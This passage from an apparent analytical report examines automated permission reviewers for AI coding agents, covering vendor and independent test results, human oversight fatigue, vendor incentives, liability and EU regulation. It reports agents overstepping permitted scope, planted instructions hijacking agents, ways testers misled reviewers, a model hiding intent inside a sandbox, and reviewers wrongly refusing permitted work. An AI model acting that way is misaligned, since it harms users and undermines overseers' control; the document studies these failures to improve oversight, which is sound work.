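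OpenAI tested detection on partly artificial cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, and 99.3% of those in which planted instructions had misled the agent. The second figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them lowers it to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the missed cases too minor to block. The reviewer scored 96.1% on a harder set, but a run in that set counted as a success if the reviewer refused at least one action, even if it approved others.

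Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intent. Such a model could make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

OpenAI also checks some actions afterwards. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), when security software raises an alert about something Codex did, a model examines the agent's logs, including the original request and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. These specialists may judge an action better than a busy developer would, but they review it only after it has happened.

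### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

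Anthropic found harm of at least that severity, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, 2.4% would be harmful, even though both modes were equally safe. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, so its sessions may well contain more for a safety system to flag. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would make the comparison unfair to auto mode.

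Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional in May and June. Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so developers who followed that advice would have used manual approval where a mistake was most likely to score 7 or more. "Manual approval" may also include sessions in which broad standing rules let most commands run without a prompt. If so, the 6.3% doesn't measure how well people review the prompts they get.

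The result is still better evidence about ordinary work than an artificial test, because the sessions were real. But Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions there were or whether it checked the model's grades against a person's. The August change of default allows a better comparison, because it moved many users to auto mode who hadn't chosen it. Anthropic could compare those users' sessions before and after the switch, including sessions its systems hadn't flagged.

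### Tests by outside firms

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with staged attacks. Anthropic then changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic. Of these, the changed reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, since the testers designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

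Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode's safeguards, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. Auto-review made a much bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, lowering the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

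### When the request doesn't state its limits

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on ordinary requests with unclear limits. AmPermBench has 128 tasks in running software systems, with requests that make the user's goal clear but don't specify exactly what the agent may touch. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's files, but the user doesn't mention ownership.

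Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran these tasks in Claude Code's auto mode and examined 253 actions that changed something. Of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, 81.0% went ahead, partly because edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, skip the reviewer. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions the reviewer checked, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the permitted scope and blocked 31.9% of those within it.

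In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers refused permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones. Claude Code's, for example, refused 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

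Using a stronger reviewer model didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a refusal. In a separate set of tasks, Claude Code with the stronger model wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

The main difficulty was missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

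| Product | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions refused, limits unstated | Permitted actions refused, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for unstated limits differ slightly from those in the first run because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. The added sentence helped the agents as well as the reviewers. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

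Some of the remaining misses came from how Codex weighs risk. Its reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A user who has forbidden an action may not want the reviewer to allow it just because the damage would be small.

Anthropic designed auto mode to refuse actions that the user hasn't clearly authorised. Anthropic's examples of such actions include guessing which job "cancel my job" refers to and deleting shared branches after a vague request to clean up. AmPermBench also tests job cancellation and branch cleanup, so many of these misses are failures by Anthropic's own standard, even if nobody gave the reviewer a specific rule against the action.

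The benchmark deliberately focuses on unclear requests, so its miss rates don't apply to all work. Yang and colleagues' samples were small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code. They also set Codex to review commands inside the sandbox that it would normally run without review. They took their added sentences from the answer key, whereas real users would have to think of the limits themselves. Still, a developer can write "change only the test copy of the database" in about ten seconds, less than the fifteen seconds spent on one careful prompt.

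The tests also make OpenAI's seven refusals harder to interpret. Assuming all seven were correct, the reviewer missed about one harmful request if it caught 90% of them, but 93 if it caught only 7%, as Codex's reviewer did on these unclear tasks.

### Automatic approval of code at Meta

Meta uses an automated system called RADAR to review finished code. RADAR approves low-risk changes and sends the rest to people. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, report that by May 2026 RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. If a person would have spent ten minutes reviewing each merged change, RADAR saved about 55,000 hours.

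Most AI-written changes have to pass three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law and changes from unapproved sources.
- A risk score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in Meta's live systems.
- A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find only safe kinds of edits, such as removing unused code or adding tests.

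RADAR also uses the track record of each source of changes. Meta's coding agent works from prewritten sets of instructions for particular jobs, and Meta tracks the results of each set separately. A set qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reversed them. Approved changes wait before they merge so that a person can still object. The default is stricter for developers' own changes. Only the lowest-risk 5% can merge before a person reviews them, and those that pass an even stricter check can skip that later review.

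Changes that RADAR reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't mean that automated review is fifty times safer. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes, by Meta's score, contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the riskiest group's rate, whoever reviewed them.

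More useful evidence comes from Meta's decision to relax the limit on the risk score from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety remained stable, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after, and other parts of the system were changing at the same time. They add in a footnote that experts examined every incident. Its wording seems to mean that the experts thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

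With the automated reviewer, the median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than with human reviewers. The paper also reports an "over 330%" reduction in the time to close a change, which can't be literally true because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%.

Code review also teaches developers about parts of the system they didn't write. Adams and colleagues think Meta currently loses little of this learning, because RADAR handles different changes from the ones people usually review. They expect this may change as automation spreads.

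### What the user saves and what goes unseen

The database example allows a rough comparison between an automated reviewer and a person. If each action has an expected loss of $2.00, as in that example, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot have a total expected loss of $1,440. Checking them all costs $180 of the developer's time. A developer who catches half of the harmful actions prevents $720 of the expected loss, for a net gain of $540.

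An automated reviewer that takes no user time does better than this careful developer if it catches more than 37.5% of the harmful actions. To do better than someone who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it needs to catch only about 1%. OpenAI's test scores are far above both thresholds. On AmPermBench, Claude Code's 46% in the November test is just above the higher threshold, and Codex's 7% is well below it. These comparisons don't count wrong refusals. They also assume that the developer would do no better on unclear requests than on clear ones, though the developer would often know the limit that the request left unstated.

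Automated review is therefore an improvement for an inattentive user by almost any of these figures. A careful developer gains less and could lose protection, especially after giving a vague instruction about a valuable system. The developer could recover much of that protection with little effort by stating the limits and writing an "ask" rule for the few most dangerous commands.

Users also see less of what the agent does. Someone who approves commands one by one can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, even when every command is harmless. With automated review, they may find out only from the finished work. When the reviewer repeatedly refuses commands, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the user has to judge a command from a session they may not have followed for hours.

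### The checks that still reach a person

Fewer prompts could help people read each one more carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but tires. In one version, the detection rate starts to fall after 25 prompts, reaches 50% at the 50th and stays at 20% from the 65th onward. When this reviewer was sent all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, although some dangerous actions then ran without review.

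That result follows from Turan's assumption about tiredness, not from tests on people. The simulated reviewer is also equally attentive however rare harmful actions are, so the model can't show what happens when a prompt appears only every few weeks. People miss more targets when targets are rare, but that effect depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, which an automated reviewer could raise considerably. In the earlier calculation, harmful actions made up one in 1,000 requests but one in 11 refused requests.

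Yan's experiment comes closest to testing this with people. Participants who saw only the prompts that a model passed on to them spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for people who judged every action, but they approved slightly more of the overreach. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the model may have left them the harder decisions, which would explain the extra time. Still, there is no sign that fewer prompts led people to stop more overreach. Seven of every ten prompts involved overreach, so the experiment doesn't show how well people catch rare harm.

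Other studies suggest that the remaining prompts need more context. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included evidence of what the agent had already done. Adding a summary of the likely consequence seemed to help further, but by an uncertain amount. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, a far larger share than a user would see at work.

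People can also check a lot without finding the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They felt about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught most. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

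None of these studies measures how many harmful actions people stop among the few that an automated reviewer refers to them during ordinary work. This matters because the user never sees the harmful actions that the reviewer approves, and can only confirm or overturn its refusals. Suppose the reviewer refuses 90% of harmful requests, three in seven refusals reach the user, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and the user approves 46% of those, the rate for filtered prompts in Yan's experiment. If the approved actions then run, the share of harmful requests stopped falls from 90% to about 72%. The user would mainly contribute by approving harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refused.

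Planting test prompts would be harder with an automated reviewer than under manual approval. At three prompts per 10,000 actions, a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a week would see one about every three weeks. One planted prompt a month would nearly double the number the developer sees, and might make them more alert than usual. A vendor would have to plant prompts very rarely, across thousands of users, to measure their attention without changing it.

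## What vendors gain and lose from careful review

A vendor whose agent stops for approval loses some paid work and annoys some customers, and it gets little credit for the accidents this prevents. But a bad enough accident can also cost the vendor money. The amount of review a vendor prefers depends on how these losses compare.

### A model of the vendor's choice

Suppose a vendor decides how many minutes of checking its agent requires per task, and call that number r. Each minute costs the user w in working time. H(r) is the expected harm that still gets through, which falls as r rises. For everyone together, checking and harm cost:

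**total cost = w × r + H(r)**

The vendor doesn't pay for the user's time. It loses a smaller amount, f, for each minute of checking, because the agent does less paid work and some customers switch to a product that interrupts them less. It also bears only a share of the harm, s, through refunds, legal claims and lost sales:

**vendor's loss = f × r + s × H(r)**

Requiring another minute of checking is worthwhile for everyone combined if it prevents more than w of harm. The vendor benefits only if that minute prevents more than f ÷ s of harm, so the vendor requires too little checking whenever f ÷ s is greater than w.

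Take a long task on the online shop's code that would cause $20 of expected harm if nobody checked it. The developer's time is worth $1 a minute, and the vendor loses 10 cents for each minute of checking. Detection follows the curve that Lijo borrowed from search theory, with an average of five minutes needed to find a fault. The vendor's choice then depends on its share of the harm:

| Vendor's share of the harm | Checking it would require | Harm that gets through | Total cost |
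|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | None | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 5% | 3.5 minutes | $10.00 | $13.47 |
| 10% | 6.9 minutes | $5.00 | $11.93 |
| 20% | 10.4 minutes | $2.50 | $12.90 |

Total cost is lowest at 6.9 minutes of review. The vendor would choose that amount if it bore 10% of the harm, because it also bears 10% of the cost of review. With a smaller share of the harm, it would require too little review, and with a larger share, it would require too much and waste the user's time. The figures are invented, but they show that a vendor doesn't have to pay for all the harm to require the right amount of review.

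The model assumes that people use the required minutes to check. If they mostly click through, so that finding a fault takes 30 minutes on average, the first minute costs $1 and prevents only about 67 cents of harm. The cheapest policy is then no checking, and a vendor that drops such prompts to please its customers also lowers the total cost. The vendor would still have too little reason to make prompts easier to judge, since it would pay for all of that work and receive only part of the savings from the harm prevented.

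### When the vendor has reason to be careful

Customers could correct the problem themselves if they weighed harm and delay accurately when choosing a product. An individual developer can't easily weigh them accurately. If an agent does serious damage once in every ten years of a developer's work, most users will never see it happen. A company with 1,000 developers would see about 100 cases a year and would have good reason to ask the vendor for controls.

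Some large customers demand controls on agents. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro hated approving prompts, but that skipping permissions altogether was too dangerous for the company to allow, on security and legal grounds. Another Claude Code customer, the healthcare technology company Garner Health, gave the tool to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager said that letting everyone build their own workflows without usage monitoring would be very dangerous.

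Regulators can also make businesses pay for harm. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects businesses that use agents to monitor them, test their outputs and intervene when they misbehave. According to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*, this guidance is not legally binding, but the CMA will not accept an agent's autonomy as a mitigating factor. TLT's *Agentic AI* notes that breaches of UK consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The threat of a fine gives a business that uses another company's agent a reason to demand better controls from that company.

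An incident can even cost a vendor more than it costs the user. If an agent destroys $2,000 worth of data and the news drives away five customers who each pay $1,200 a year, the vendor loses $6,000 in annual sales. Its share of the harm is then 300%, and it would prefer more checking than is good for its users. This happens only if other customers hear about the incident and blame the product.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, says that doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a barrier to adoption (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Vendors should therefore be able to win sales by reducing those doubts. But the prospect of sales is evidently not always a strong enough motive, because the paper also says that existing methods could have prevented many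 recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt good practices.

### What an extra minute does to the vendor's income

The vendor's loss from checking depends partly on what it charges for. Suppose a developer spends one more minute reviewing an agent's work while the agent waits:

| The vendor charges for | Effect of the minute on income | Effect if the check stops bad work |
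|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Falls if the agent would have kept working, or just arrives later | Falls by the price of the wasted run, less any payment for redoing it |
| Seats | None, and computing costs may fall slightly | None, with fewer wasted runs to pay for |
| Outcomes | None, though the fee may arrive later | Falls by the whole fee, unless the agent still succeeds |

An agent that uses $6 worth of tokens an hour earns its vendor 10 cents a minute before costs. A minute's pause for review only postpones that income if the developer has a fixed list of tasks, but the vendor loses it if the developer keeps the agent busy all day. A pause long enough for the prompt cache to expire can raise the developer's bill, although some of the increase covers the cost of reprocessing the conversation.

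Checking the plan can matter much more to a vendor that charges by the token. If a developer rejects a mistaken plan that would have cost $5 to carry out, the customer saves $5 and the vendor loses $5 in sales. A missed mistake may even increase sales, if the customer later pays for the agent to repair it. A vendor whose agent wastes money will presumably lose customers over time, but its monthly income can be higher in the meantime.

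A vendor that charges by the seat earns the same each month however slowly people work, and loses money only if they cancel. Suppose a $100 seat normally has a 3% chance of cancellation each month, and ten extra minutes of prompts per working day raise this to 4%. The average customer then stays 25 months instead of 33 and pays about $833 less. That customer spends 5,000 minutes on the extra prompts, so the vendor loses about 17 cents a minute, compared with the token seller's 10 cents. Seat pricing therefore prevents an immediate loss from review, but the vendor is still under pressure to make the product feel fast.

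With outcome pricing, a human check affects the vendor's income mainly when it changes the result. If a customer service vendor charges $0.99 for each case its agent resolves, and a reviewer takes over one case in 20, the vendor loses about 5 cents per case on average. It can avoid some of this loss by also charging for handoffs, as Intercom now does for planned ones. Returning the fee when a result is wrong would give the vendor a small stake in accuracy. If the agent mistakenly refunds a shopper $50, the $0.99 fee is only 2% of the loss.

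### Completed work is easy to count

None of these schemes pays for the quality of a review, which is hard to measure. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If time spent on one task leaves less for the others, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The employer may do better with a smaller bonus, a fixed salary, or a separate employee for the task that is hard to measure.

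Developers who supervise agents face the same choice when they can spend 20 minutes either reading the last pull request or working on another task. If their company counts merged pull requests, only the other task earns them credit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests after management told engineers to double their output. The theory predicts this decline, but the company also deliberately sent more code to automated review, which may explain some or all of it.

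Vendors, too, can measure delay more easily than harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors how often Auto-review interrupts work in normal use, its approval and refusal rates, the delay it adds and how often users override it. To look for dangerous actions that slip through, the company relies on special tests and on attempts to fool the reviewer. An extra second of delay will show up in the daily figures, but a harmful approval may not show up until someone notices the damage. A team judged on the daily figures would therefore find it easier to demonstrate progress on speed, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI neglects safety.

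Careless approval can also affect how the model is trained. In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the model's developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training can teach the model to produce more plans of this kind, which encourage even less scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is not a reliable sign of what the developer wants, which is a correct action that someone has properly examined. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not measure it in a real product.

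Mitchell and colleagues' proposed remedies include dropping targets for output volume and giving review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports both. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring reviewers directly, by planting known errors or checking whether they spend longer on complicated actions. This would make good review easier to reward, but reviewers might learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully. Employers could also use the data for surveillance.

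### Auto mode as a test of the model

Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Under the model, a vendor would measure and advertise roughly this kind of figure. The figure doesn't establish that auto mode caused the increase, because auto mode was optional on those plans before August, and developers who already delegated a lot of work to agents had the most reason to turn it on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared auto mode users with their colleagues or with their own earlier output.

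The number of pull requests is also an incomplete measure of productivity. It would rise if developers split the same work into smaller pieces, and it doesn't show how many changes were useful or later needed repair. Even if the whole increase is real, someone has to review the extra work. At 20 minutes per review, a team of ten developers that went from 200 pull requests a month to 250 would need nearly 17 more hours of review a month. The colleagues who do that review might not get credit for it, even though the developers who opened the pull requests would.

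Other parts of Anthropic's conduct fit the model less well. It has published its automated reviewer's miss rates, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These measures add friction, so a vendor that cared only about how much work was completed this month would not choose them.

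They do make sense for a vendor that expects to lose customers after serious incidents. Anthropic removes prompts from routine work, where delay is the bigger problem, and keeps obstacles where one mistake could be disastrous. It also stopped charging most subscribers for the automated reviewer's tokens, giving up some income to make the mode with fewer interruptions more attractive. When it changed the default, it left Enterprise customers on the old one at first so that their administrators had time to review the change. That is consistent with large customers having more influence, though changes to managed accounts also take longer to roll out for practical reasons.

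Customers match their review to the stakes more closely than the default setting does. A cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reads each review that Claude writes for a colleague before it goes out. Garner's manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These customers value auto mode partly because they can switch it off, but they may be more careful than most, since Vorwerck wrote the article for Anthropic about satisfied customers.

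### What outside access would add

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested", but in the published results, only the experiment with paid testers and the comparison of flagged sessions include manual approval. The tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs measure how well software resists attacks, and Anthropic gives no figures for how people would have done on them.

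A company that runs its own study can publish accurate figures and still influence the results by choosing what to measure. It decides which commands to plant, which sessions to count and when to stop collecting data. Hiring an outside firm leaves some of these choices to that firm. Trajectory Labs, for example, kept its attack scenarios hidden from Anthropic and built the same browser connection for Claude Code and Codex. But Anthropic commissioned the evaluation. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, which may have made them less effective against some newer models than others. Anthropic disclosed this, along with the versions and settings it used, so readers can judge the comparison.

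Vendor studies are most convincing when the result is too large for such choices to explain, or when it goes against the vendor's interest. The 75-point gap between Anthropic's paid testers and its automated reviewer is probably that large, at least for inattentive users. But independent tests with unclear requests found far more misses by automated reviewers than the vendors' own tests did. Independent researchers make choices too, and they may get more attention for finding a flaw, but they don't all have a stake in the same answer.

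Outsiders can test a product on artificial tasks without the vendor's help, but only a vendor or a very large customer has enough data to measure rare harm in ordinary use. If serious harm occurred in one session in 10,000 under manual approval and one in 20,000 under auto mode, a randomised comparison would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 25 sessions a week per developer, that is about 4,700 developers in each group for four weeks, and more if accidents cluster among particular users.

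Such a study would be credible only if the vendor let researchers choose the sessions, including ones its safety systems hadn't flagged. The researchers would need to see the commands, the refusals of harmless actions and the amount of harm people found later, and they would need the right to publish a disappointing result. Customers' code is confidential, so the researchers might have to work inside the vendor's systems and take away only totals. A vendor could also assign the default at random for a few weeks when it next introduces a change, so that the comparison didn't depend on which mode users had chosen.

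### Who takes the blame

A vendor can also bear less of the harm without preventing any of it if someone else takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had only minutes to make sense of a confusing situation.

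An approval click can put a developer in the same position. The online shop's developer might approve a command that damages the live database because the prompt didn't show which database it would change. The log would record that a person authorised the command, but not that the prompt left out this information. Gusto's engineer accepts this responsibility: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That seems fair for someone who knows the system and checks production commands by hand, but less fair for someone answering the eightieth prompt of the day about a script they can't see.

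In its primer, Data & Society says that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have enough control to act in time. It therefore treats oversight as a responsibility that users share with the companies that build and deploy agents.

Contracts have tended to leave more of the loss from errors with the user, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for individual users in the United States did. OpenAI required users to evaluate the accuracy of output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic told them not to rely on Claude's outputs or actions without confirming them independently. OpenAI limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the past 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's limit was similar but counted only six months. Of the $2,000 it costs to repair the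 database, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 (12%) from OpenAI or $120 (6%) from Anthropic. Consumer law can override such limits in some places, and large customers often negotiate their own contracts.

Where a contract doesn't settle who bears the loss from an agent's mistake, the law doesn't clearly settle it either. *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, from the Brussels research centre CERRE, finds that existing EU rules give little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or makes a payment it shouldn't have. CERRE warns that this uncertainty gives consumers little reason to trust agents and providers little incentive to offer them.

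If approving an action shifts blame to the user, a vendor might want many quick, uninformative prompts, which each take only a second or two and leave a record of consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead been replacing prompts with automated reviewers. Perhaps the friction of prompts hurts them more than the record helps, or their contracts already protect them enough. Automated review also leaves no record that the user approved the action, so a customer can more easily argue that the vendor's software made the mistake.

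### The argument over approving every action

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make people worse at supervising them. As an agent does more of the work, its user has fewer chances to practise the skills needed to judge that work and loses track of what is going on. When something unusual happens, the agent hands the problem to a person who is no longer prepared for it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same effect among industrial operators as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues think it is worse with agents, whose overseers are usually also their users.

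They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They also reject the idea that better explanations will be enough, since tired people may not read them and may trust wrong ones. Their evidence that skills decline is less direct, because much of it comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports, or studies of tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. It makes the concern plausible but doesn't show how quickly a developer who uses coding agents loses the ability to review code.

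The best case against requiring approval of every action is that it makes people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts drive users to switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer restricts the agent. Other users write rules that allow far too much. At OpenAI, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and one person's settings always allowed a command that starts Codex with its protections turned off. Users who keep the prompts may approve commands they don't understand. The prompts also slow the work, because a team of agents can't work quickly if it has to stop every few minutes for permission to contact a site such as google.com.

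This argument is persuasive for routine commands, and Anthropic's figures on broad standing rules support it. It is much weaker for the few commands that could destroy something valuable, because a prompt that appears once a week is unlikely to make anyone turn on full access. Vendors also decide how easy it is to turn the protections off, and if users switch to a mode with no restrictions to avoid prompts, that is partly because the vendor offers one.

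The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues don't want people to have to approve every action either. They recommend setting limits in advance, letting software check whatever doesn't need judgement, and grouping related actions for review. At important moments, they would require more effort from reviewers, for example by asking them to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They concede that users may dislike products that discourage overreliance. In the model, the extra effort prevents harm but raises the vendor's loss from each minute of checking, so vendors are unlikely to add it unless customers ask for it or the law requires it.

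### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The company that builds such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that organisations using these systems have to provide competent people to oversee them.

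These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

An ordinary coding agent isn't a high-risk system, so Article 14 won't govern the approval prompt shown before the agent changes the online shop's database. It would apply if the shop used an agent to rank job applicants, but it generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each action. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such rules because they list what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision.

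A newer proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), deals with agents more directly. Proposed on November 11, 2026, it would set EU-wide rules on unfair commercial practices, including manipulative design. The EU already bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms, and Article 10 would extend the ban to every business with an online interface for consumers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

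Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers, such as a shopping agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the user would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet certain criteria, such as purchases above a maximum price, and could change that choice at any time. The user's choice would replace the vendor's default, and Article 10 could stop the vendor from presenting the options manipulatively. The rule excludes contracts for financial services, and it wouldn't cover actions other than making contracts, such as deleting a consumer's files.

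The proposal would also require an agent to disclose when its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest. The agent would then have to ask for confirmation, even if the user had chosen not to be asked. For such a user, a shopping agent funded by subscriptions could buy a $30 kettle without asking, but one that earned a 5% commission, or $1.50, would have to disclose this and ask first. The extra prompts would give vendors a reason to prefer subscriptions. But if an agent earned commission from nearly every shop, its users would see a disclosure with nearly every purchase and might soon stop reading them.

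In *Digitalregeln*, a set of expert comments on the proposal (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch calls the rules for shopping agents especially important because they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole still leaves too much responsibility with users. Article 26 is open to that criticism because people would have to set their level of confirmation before seeing what the agent does. In Yan's experiment, most people in that position chose to decide later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

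The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law takes effect and, according to the timetable cited in *Digitalregeln*, would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.
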